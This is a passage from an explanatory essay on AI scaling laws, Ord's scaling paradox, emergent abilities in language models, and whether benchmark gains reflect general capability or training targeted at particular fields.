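Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little training data.

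E, the irreducible term, estimates the error that no amount of compute can remove. Even the best prediction for a fair coin, a 50% probability of heads, has an error of 0.69 on every toss. Text is similarly unpredictable, because a writer can often continue a sentence in several ways.

### Why one formula says a million and the other ninety

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C is about 6 × N × D, and on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. If the developer chooses the best combination, the reducible part of the error (everything above E) is proportional to

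C^−(αβ / (α + β))

With Hoffmann's exponents, the power is −0.154. Halving the reducible part therefore takes 2^(1/0.154) times as much compute, or roughly ninety times.

In the first formula, a million times the compute halves the total error, while in the second, ninety times the compute halves only the reducible part. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With unrounded exponents, the second formula gives it an error of 1.92, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 0.23 is reducible. Ninety times the compute would cut the reducible part to about 0.11 and the total to 1.81, a fall of 6%. Under this formula, no amount of compute could halve the total to 0.96, because that is far below the irreducible 1.69.

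Kaplan's formula has no floor. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that later studies added one, as a constant, because it fitted the data better. Kaplan's team could fit their results well without it because they used smaller models, for which the reducible part is a much larger share of the error. At about 10²⁰ FLOP, within the range they tested, the Chinchilla formula makes the reducible part about a third of the total. If that third falls with a power of 0.154, the total error appears to fall with a power of about 0.05, which is what Kaplan's team found.

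The two formulas therefore give similar predictions for small models but different ones for large models. For a model of Chinchilla's size, Kaplan's formula predicts that ten times the compute will reduce the error by 11%. The Chinchilla formula predicts a reduction of less than 4%, even though its number looks more favorable.

Kaplan and colleagues expected their trend to level off, since language is partly unpredictable. They guessed from a conflict between their formulas that this would happen by about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, at an error of around 1.7, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten. That error is close to Hoffmann's 1.69 partly by luck, because the two teams trained on different text. The largest models have long since passed that amount of compute, so the 2020 trend line is no longer a sound way to forecast their error.

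The figure of ninety is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original formula fitted the data badly, because the fitting software had stopped too early and the published exponents were rounded. The original formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter. The corrected formula matches Chinchilla's ratio, and with its exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, halving the reducible part takes about 49 times the compute instead of ninety. The exponents in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), fitted to a different collection of web text, imply about 51 times.

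*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, describes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between experimental settings. The laws are most reliable for models similar to the ones researchers fitted them to.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord finds it paradoxical that scaling has produced impressive AI even though the scaling laws show very poor returns. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1, for example, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. When steady gains require exponentially more resources, computer scientists usually regard it as a sign of brute force.

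GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Both were clearly better than their predecessors, but Ord points out that people would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources in any field. He also uses Kaplan's law to show that the compute required grows with the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is defined as one divided by the error. The algorithms computer scientists consider practical rarely have powers above three.

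Ord's arithmetic is right, but the 20th power makes the returns look worse than they are because it counts error that no model could remove. If accuracy means one divided by the reducible error, the required compute grows as about the 6.5th power of accuracy using the Chinchilla exponents, or the 5.6th using the corrected ones. Ord also finds Chinchilla's results worse than Kaplan's, because the curve of total error against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Irreducible error bends the curve this way even if the reducible part keeps falling at a constant rate. The correction weakens the paradox but doesn't remove it, because a power of six is still steep.

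The paradox also has a practical resolution, from Ord himself. Amodei and others were excited by the scaling laws because AI was still cheap. A big company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the goal was a technology that might do more than half of all human work. This resembles Garfinkel's exception, in which poor returns matter little if the goal is within reach. Ord calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling", and an investor needs that predictability before paying 70 times more.

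### Exponential inputs, linear progress

If returns are logarithmic and compute grows exponentially, progress over time is linear. Suppose a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute multiplies by g each year. After t years,

score = starting score + b × log₁₀(g) × t

which is a straight line. Severe diminishing returns to compute don't show up as a slowdown over time, because developers keep multiplying the compute. On this view, the lack of explosive progress on most benchmarks doesn't mean that AI has hit a wall, since the scaling laws never predicted an explosion. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would still keep the line rising, at about a quarter of its present slope.

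The reducible error fits this description well when measured in halvings. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the Chinchilla exponents imply that the error halves every 2.8 years, and the corrected exponents imply that it halves every 2.4 years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index fits this argument less well. It has risen in a straight line since around April 2024, as expected, but about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI describes frontier training compute as growing at a steady fivefold a year since 2020. If each tenfold increase in compute still brought the same gain, compute would have had to grow about 21-fold a year to explain the faster rise. Something besides the size of training runs must have changed, perhaps the use of reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

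Ord cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. He objects that this doesn't improve the scaling behaviour, because the next step still requires the same multiplication of compute. That's true, but a threefold saving every year adds a constant amount to the slope of the line, just as a threefold increase in compute every year would. One therefore can't tell from a straight line over time whether the progress came from more chips or better methods.

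### What a small fall in error is worth

The scaling laws describe how well models predict text, but hardly anyone wants a model only for that. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in error might hide big qualitative changes, much as you can't tell from steady economic growth which inventions produced it. They also suggested that the gap between a model's error and the lowest achievable error would be a more meaningful measure than total error, and that even a small reduction in that gap might make a model significantly better.

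Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with the same amount of compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on far fewer tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Error on Wikipedia text (logarithm of perplexity) | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| Error on web pages (bits per byte) | 0.691 | 0.667 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
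| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Prediction error fell by about 4% on both kinds of text, while the share of exam questions answered wrongly fell by 19%, from 40.0% to 32.4%. Mistakes in reading comprehension fell by more than a third. Hoffmann's team cautioned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have contained some of the text used to measure prediction error. If so, the true fall in prediction error was smaller, which makes the exam gains more striking.

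The 19% fall in wrong exam answers is less puzzling when compared with the reducible error, which by the fitted formula is about 17% lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher. One pair of models can't establish a rule, and the gains were uneven. Chinchilla scored 32% on college mathematics, five points below Gopher. But the comparison shows that a few percent of total error can be a large share of what a model has left to learn.

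Long answers magnify small differences further. Suppose a problem has only one correct solution, 100 tokens long, and a model's average error on those tokens is 0.02. The model's chance of producing the whole solution is e^−(100 × 0.02), or 14%. Halving the error to 0.01 raises the chance to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. A user would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though its average error per token fell by only 0.015.

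Customers pay for completed work, so revenue need not track technical quality. Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical quality, and that revenue from each model might then pay for the next. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models, but also that the price of a given level of performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Frontier developers therefore pay heavily for each improvement, though customers content with last year's performance can now buy it for much less.

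So extra compute can make a model much more useful even when it reduces prediction error only slightly. But the magnifying effect of long answers is too weak to explain the growth in METR's time horizons. Halving the error per token, like halving the errors per minute of work, only doubles the length of task a model can complete. If the reducible error halves every two and a half to three years, task length should double about that often, but METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every four months.

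The example is crude, and error on the few tokens that decide whether a task succeeds may fall much faster than average error. If it doesn't, most of the growth in time horizons must have come from something other than larger initial training runs.

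## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but fewer than researchers first thought. Many reported jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until it is nearly complete. Other jumps remain under smoother scoring, but even they are weak evidence that general intelligence emerges on its own, because developers mostly produced them by buying more compute.

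### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Most of their evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few worked examples, then answers a new question without further training. On each task, scores stayed near random guessing as training compute rose, then climbed well above it. The table gives the smallest model that succeeded.

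| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from writing out the steps of 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gains from reasoning step by step on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
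| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling a word's senses apart (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds differ by a factor of about 28,000 in compute. Most of those in the full list fall between 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Several of the largest models of the time were also in that range, with few models just below it, so the clustering may reflect which models were available to test rather than a critical size at which many abilities arrive together. The largest GPT-3 model used 13 times as much compute as the next largest. At the fivefold annual growth of recent years, frontier compute takes about 19 months to increase that much, so an ability that seems to appear between two neighbouring points on the chart could have developed slowly.

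### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation: models improve smoothly, and the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. For a ten-token answer:

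| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

The first column rises smoothly, but the second goes from almost nothing to a large majority. The weakest model would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a chart would make the ability look absent. The third column describes the same four models and shows no sudden change.

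Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, the ability appeared abruptly when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. After they generated enough additional test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under exact scoring.

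They next examined BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, which both give full credit or none. The researchers also made abilities appear to jump by changing the scoring. Image networks that reconstructed pictures with steadily falling error seemed to gain the ability suddenly when only pictures below a certain error were counted.

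"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some reported emergent abilities came from how researchers analyzed the results, but it doesn't claim that language models can't have such abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that prediction error fell steadily as small models grew, even while scores stayed flat. But they couldn't tell from the error at what size scores would start to rise sharply.

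Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who needs a working program, a rise in that score from 11% to 82% is a real change, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots the scores of more than 30 models, all trained on the same body of text, against their prediction error instead of their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed near chance until the error fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise, regardless of the model's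 size.

Du's team still found the threshold on the exam questions when they used a smooth measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. They therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with lower prediction error have and models with higher error don't. This definition handles a case that was a problem for the old one. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters and less compute, because Meta had trained it on more and better-filtered text.

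Schaeffer's team found that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under another smooth measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Du and colleagues showed that this score can halve without the model learning anything about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that is fully confident in a random option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. In Du's experiments, the score improved before the model reached the threshold, but it only beat 0.75 afterwards.

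However, these thresholds are bends in a curve rather than leaps, since scores climbed gradually as the error fell below 2.2. The 2.2 figure also depends on the training text and how the software divides it into tokens, so other developers can't use it for their own models.

It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If they are right, the best-known case of broad knowledge appearing suddenly is partly a case of models learning the test format. But format can't explain everything, because Du's team used a similar one for RACE, a reading test, and scores there improved from the beginning. Du's team suspects that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder.

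### Luck and the inside of the network

Before training, developers fill a network with random numbers, and they usually train only one model of each size. Zhao's team trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, changing only the random seed that sets those starting numbers and the order of the data. They then tested the models on sums slightly longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

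Suppose 20% of models learn an ability at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. Someone who trains one model of each size will often see failure, failure and success, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size, though a lucky model could have had it at the first. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues switched to a smooth measure, the model's largest error on any token in the answer. Their result therefore contradicts part of each side's case, because the jump in a single model is real but doesn't mark a fixed size at which the ability becomes possible.

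They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They scrambled part of its upper layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most versions couldn't produce valid answers. At 10%, the versions split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them succeeded. A model three times larger succeeded consistently at 10%.

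Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when its performance jumps. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smallest models never learned it. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

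The ability to repeat a sequence appeared at the same time as the two attention patterns it needs. One links each token to the one before it, and the other copies from the earlier occurrence. To test whether these patterns caused the jump in ability, Baherwani and colleagues took a copy of the model saved just before the jump and forced 16 of its attention heads (the units that each compute their own pattern) to use the patterns from just after it. The older copy then gained most of the missing ability. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, they steered a small transformer's attention to the right positions from the start. It learned smoothly and almost at once, so learning where to attend had been the slow part.

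In a stranger delay called grokking, some networks memorise their training examples, seem to stop improving, and much later begin to solve new examples almost perfectly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the discovery to Power and colleagues in 2022. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), small transformers trained on multi-step reasoning problems gradually replace a set of connections that memorises with a more efficient set that generalises. Accuracy can therefore jump even though the internal change is gradual, so *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends measuring the two separately.

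Most of this evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than current ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Li and colleagues, who found that grokking also occurs during the training of large language models, at different times for different subjects.

### Can developers predict a jump?

If small models have a tiny but nonzero success rate, a developer can measure it by sampling enough answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling until one or two answers are correct and estimating the success rate from the number of attempts. This can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries from one that never succeeds. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing produces correct answers.

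Snell's team found another early signal by training weak models on examples of a task. These models began to beat chance at a higher prediction error than they otherwise would have, and more examples raised that threshold further. By varying the number of examples and extrapolating to almost none, the team could estimate the error at which models without this training would beat chance. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times more compute, about ten months of growth at the frontier.

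Snell and colleagues located the threshold to within 0.1 of its true error on all four benchmarks they tested, and often much closer. That is precise for small models, whose error falls quickly as compute increases. For a model of Chinchilla's size, however, the usual scaling law implies that a difference of 0.1 can represent roughly 30 to 40 times as much compute. The method would therefore have to be far more accurate to give useful warnings for today's frontier models.

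Multiple-choice results are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises its probability for the right answer from 1% to 5%, but raises its probability for one wrong option from 0.5% to 6%. It has improved on the measure that scaling laws track, but its answer has changed from right to wrong. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a science benchmark. The log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

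Later work also suggests that benchmark scores in general are hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed data from earlier studies and found that task scores usually followed no predictable law. Sudden improvements were common, but so were scores that showed no trend or fell as models grew. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions, but that the law frequently fails when models come from different developers with different training methods.

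Researchers have also started to forecast when an ability will appear within a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the ability could never appear. Earlier work lacked this sensible test, but with only 18 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%.

### Sudden gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce especially sharp jumps, because it has nothing to strengthen until the model succeeds at least once. Suppose a model's success rate starts at 0.01% and doubles every 50 training steps. The rate takes about 330 steps to reach 1%, a rise that is barely visible on an ordinary chart. It reaches 32% after another 250 steps.

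In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed a model gain an ability suddenly during training. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A model with four billion parameters failed the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, since it never found one. The researchers began instead with partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then it improved abruptly to nearly 100%.

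Researchers disagree about whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 with 64 attempts, so a jump in its standard score would have reflected greater reliability. *KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for a model trained to search for information over many steps. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, though the original might have caught up with more attempts. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for new abilities, but it depended on partial credit that led the model towards its first solution.

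*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the model can do beforehand. In its experiments, reinforcement learning improved only models that could already reach some correct solutions. Models that had mastered the separate steps but never combined them successfully did not improve until they had seen examples of the steps combined.

Across a whole training run, the gains can be fairly regular. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models them with an S-curve:

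pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, a model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M and 91% at ten times M. The formula describes the rise well, even though the middle looks abrupt. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves reliably predicted maths results at up to twice the compute used to fit them, and were less reliable for coding and planning. A developer can use such a curve to help decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict the next generation of models.

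### What a jump would prove

The Word in Context test shows how a sudden ability can support the spending account. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. Its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and did not expect more scale to be enough. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design changes they had suggested. Google had paid for a larger training run of much the same kind, with about eight times the compute.

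Jumps count against the prediction that abilities improve by increments, at least for single skills, but they are compatible with smooth progress overall. Michaud and colleagues have suggested that language consists of many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If models acquire thousands of these skills at different points, average performance improves smoothly even though each skill appears abruptly. This would explain why prediction error and broad indexes follow steady trends while individual benchmarks jump. It is still a hypothesis, but the results from Pythia fit it well.

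A developer paying to train a model with ten times the compute can estimate how much prediction error will fall, but not which new abilities the model will have. Some of those abilities could be dangerous, and tests on a smaller model might miss them.

A sudden jump in ability would support the exponential-growth account if it came without more compute, better data or better training. The closest case in these experiments is that some models gained an ability that others of the same size, trained with the same compute, lacked because of a different random seed. That difference is due to chance, so it gives no reason to expect the next jump to come sooner.

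## Have models become smarter in general, or better at what they were trained for?

Language models have improved at nearly everything benchmarks measure, and a model that leads on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Growing general intelligence could explain this pattern, but so could developers training their models for every field at once. Comparisons between developers suggest that a model gains most in the fields its developer trained it for. The best evidence for a more general ability is that the newest models quickly learn unfamiliar games.

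### Scores that rise together

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compiles the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The models came from 21 families, each made up of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way.

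The researchers used principal component analysis to find out how many separate abilities lay behind the scores. The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If the eight benchmarks measured unrelated abilities that varied equally, each sum would account for about an eighth of the variation. Instead, the first accounted for nearly 80%, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

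Within a family, the first component followed a simple formula:

general capability = a × log(C) + b

C is training compute, and a and b differ from family to family. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family, so every tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of capability. Developers train all the models in a family in much the same way, so they got these gains without working on each benchmark separately. This is good evidence that larger training runs improve many abilities at once, but weaker evidence that one ability helps another, because a large collection of web text already contains mathematics, code and most other things that the benchmarks test.

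Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of multi-step work with software tools, using only simple benchmark scores and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. The prediction was precise, and programming ability mattered most.

Epoch AI's later analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used newer and more varied benchmarks, including questions about videos and tests of computer use. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. The fall from 80% to about half doesn't show that models have become more specialised, because the benchmarks and models were different. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its table with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

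Epoch AI separately compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The description of the method swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) So models' ranking in mathematics predicts their ranking in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

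### Why a general factor can mislead

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one. Because customers want models that can do many things, developers work on all of these abilities, and all the scores rise.

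Both narrow and general gains have precedents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict web text, but they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Models' scores in different fields can rise together even if no general ability links them. Suppose that training in mathematics does nothing for coding, and vice versa. Three developers have budgets of 1, 10 and 100, and each splits its budget equally between the two fields. If a tenfold increase in spending on a field adds 20 points to the score, their models might score 20, 40 and 60 in both. The scores correlate perfectly, although neither skill helps the other. The skills' independence becomes visible when a fourth developer, also with a budget of 100, spends 90% of it on mathematics. Its model scores 65 in mathematics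 and 46 in coding.

A shared cause doesn't have to be very strong to make benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. If each benchmark has a correlation of 0.85 with developers' total spending, and nothing else connects the benchmarks, then in the simplest statistical model any two of them have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. That is almost exactly the median correlation Epoch AI found. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about training compute and release date. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks correlate more when they cover many years of models than when they cover a few months.

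Comparing models only with one another also hides any weakness they all share. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it, however easy people find it. If every developer trained for mathematics and neglected spatial reasoning, the index would rate spatial tests as hard and the models as generally capable. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Conversely, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite great strength in its own field, as Epoch AI notes.

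### What different developers get for their effort

Developers with similar resources but different priorities are roughly like the fourth developer in the example. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component, associated with strength at operating computers and other multi-step work and with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst couldn't interpret this combination until a colleague recognized it as Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

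Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other multi-step software work, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That is some evidence that models have become better at what they were trained for rather than smarter in general. Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence, because the statistical component behind this pattern was only slightly larger than one would expect in random data.

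The pattern has lasted, however. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' overall scores with their scores in each field. Most generations did better at software engineering than their overall scores implied and worse at mathematics, though by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the shortfall in mathematics was less than a point. The scores alone don't show whether Anthropic put more effort into mathematics or general improvement narrowed the gap without it.

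GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the opposite profile. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it an overall ECI of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless calls the model state of the art in software engineering.

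These scores are on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation keeps each benchmark's estimated difficulty from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering therefore equals about five months of recent progress at the frontier. This is noticeable but small beside the gains that leading models have made in both fields since 2023. The evidence from rival developers rules out the possibility that a single ability determines performance in every field, but it doesn't rule out a large shared component.

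Gains can also be uneven within a single developer's line of models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated office projects, each representing several weeks of work with thousands of files. Astra's overall rating was about 90 points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its analysis was better, but its presentation was worse. Presentation is partly a matter of taste, but it matters to a customer who needs a finished report.

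### Progress where a computer can check the answer

Models have improved especially fast at mathematics and coding. The usual explanation is that computers can check the results, and reinforcement learning depends on such checks. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or run a piece of code to see whether it works, millions of times at little cost. A business plan is harder to check, because its results may take years to appear and depend partly on luck.

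The most striking reported results are in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. Lean provides reliable feedback that most human work lacks, though finding a proof is still hard.

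A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. He continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but together with GPT-6.2's large gain on log-perplexity, it suggests that a model can improve at prediction without becoming a better assistant.

Developers buy or build training environments to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a mock accounting system, with tasks and a way to grade the results. Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in specialised data of this kind for particular industries, and considers this investment stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's profile. If skill in coding made models good accountants, developers would have less reason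 to pay for accounting exercises.

Even if skills transfer between fields, a developer could buy accounting exercises to improve a model that already does well, or because practice in many different settings is what produces a general ability. Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning might transfer very well between fields even while developers spend heavily on each one. To test for transfer, a developer could train two copies of a model, giving one extra coding exercises, and then test both on accounting. The difference in their results would measure transfer directly, unlike the size of the training budget or a table of benchmark scores.

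Developers may not need much transfer if they can train models on tasks from enough fields. The technology writer Steve Newman, whom Epoch AI quotes, asks how far they can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning adding them to the kinds of task a model trains on. Epoch AI doubts that this approach has a limit in principle. But without much transfer, developers would have to pay for every percentage point gained on every benchmark, and broad improvement would last only as long as investment did. In this respect, the contingent world is almost the same as the view that spending explains recent gains.

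### Does skill at mathematics spread?

Robin Hanson's November 2026 essay on the dimensions of intelligence begins by arguing that a country could teach only mathematics, choose the best students for its most important jobs and do fairly well, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily too. But it wouldn't get rich by training most of its people in mathematics and selling their advice to the world, because there is little demand for mathematical advice and mathematical skill doesn't raise productivity enough in other occupations.

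Much of the confusion about AI benchmarks comes from mixing up mathematics as a sign of general ability with mathematics as the source of it. A high mathematics score is a good sign of general ability in a person who had the same schooling as everyone else, but a weaker sign in a model whose developer gave it enormous amounts of practice in mathematics.

Hanson thinks intelligence is mostly a large collection of particular skills, and he applies this view to recursive self-improvement. He expects automated research to improve AI first at mathematics and coding, and he thinks the resulting system would still have to acquire most other skills separately. He is also unsure that progress has accelerated as much as METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest, since developers may have optimized for the metrics or made a one-time gain by moving compute to reinforcement learning.

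Hanson's economic evidence is less convincing. He observes that AI hasn't done much to improve most other jobs. Even in software, he says, programmers' total wages haven't noticeably risen, though economists would expect them to if AI made programmers much more productive. But that expectation depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. If software becomes half as expensive to produce and customers buy only 50% more of it, total spending on software falls. There has also been little time for an effect to appear. Companies that employ programmers began to take AI agents seriously only recently, and many haven't yet made a full year's hiring plan with them in mind.

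Organisations also slow the adoption of AI. An AI agent might rewrite a company's code to run three times faster, and the company might still reject the change because no employee has time to understand and check it. Market evidence is harder for developers to manipulate than capability charts, and people who regard AI as a normal technology often trust it more. But wages and sales reflect adoption as well as ability, so a weak effect on the economy doesn't show that models lack general skills.

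Hanson's view has better support in the work models do. METR's tests showed that models do much worse on tasks that need judgement than on software tasks. Tasks that need judgement require intelligence, but they give a model no quick and reliable way to learn what good work looks like.

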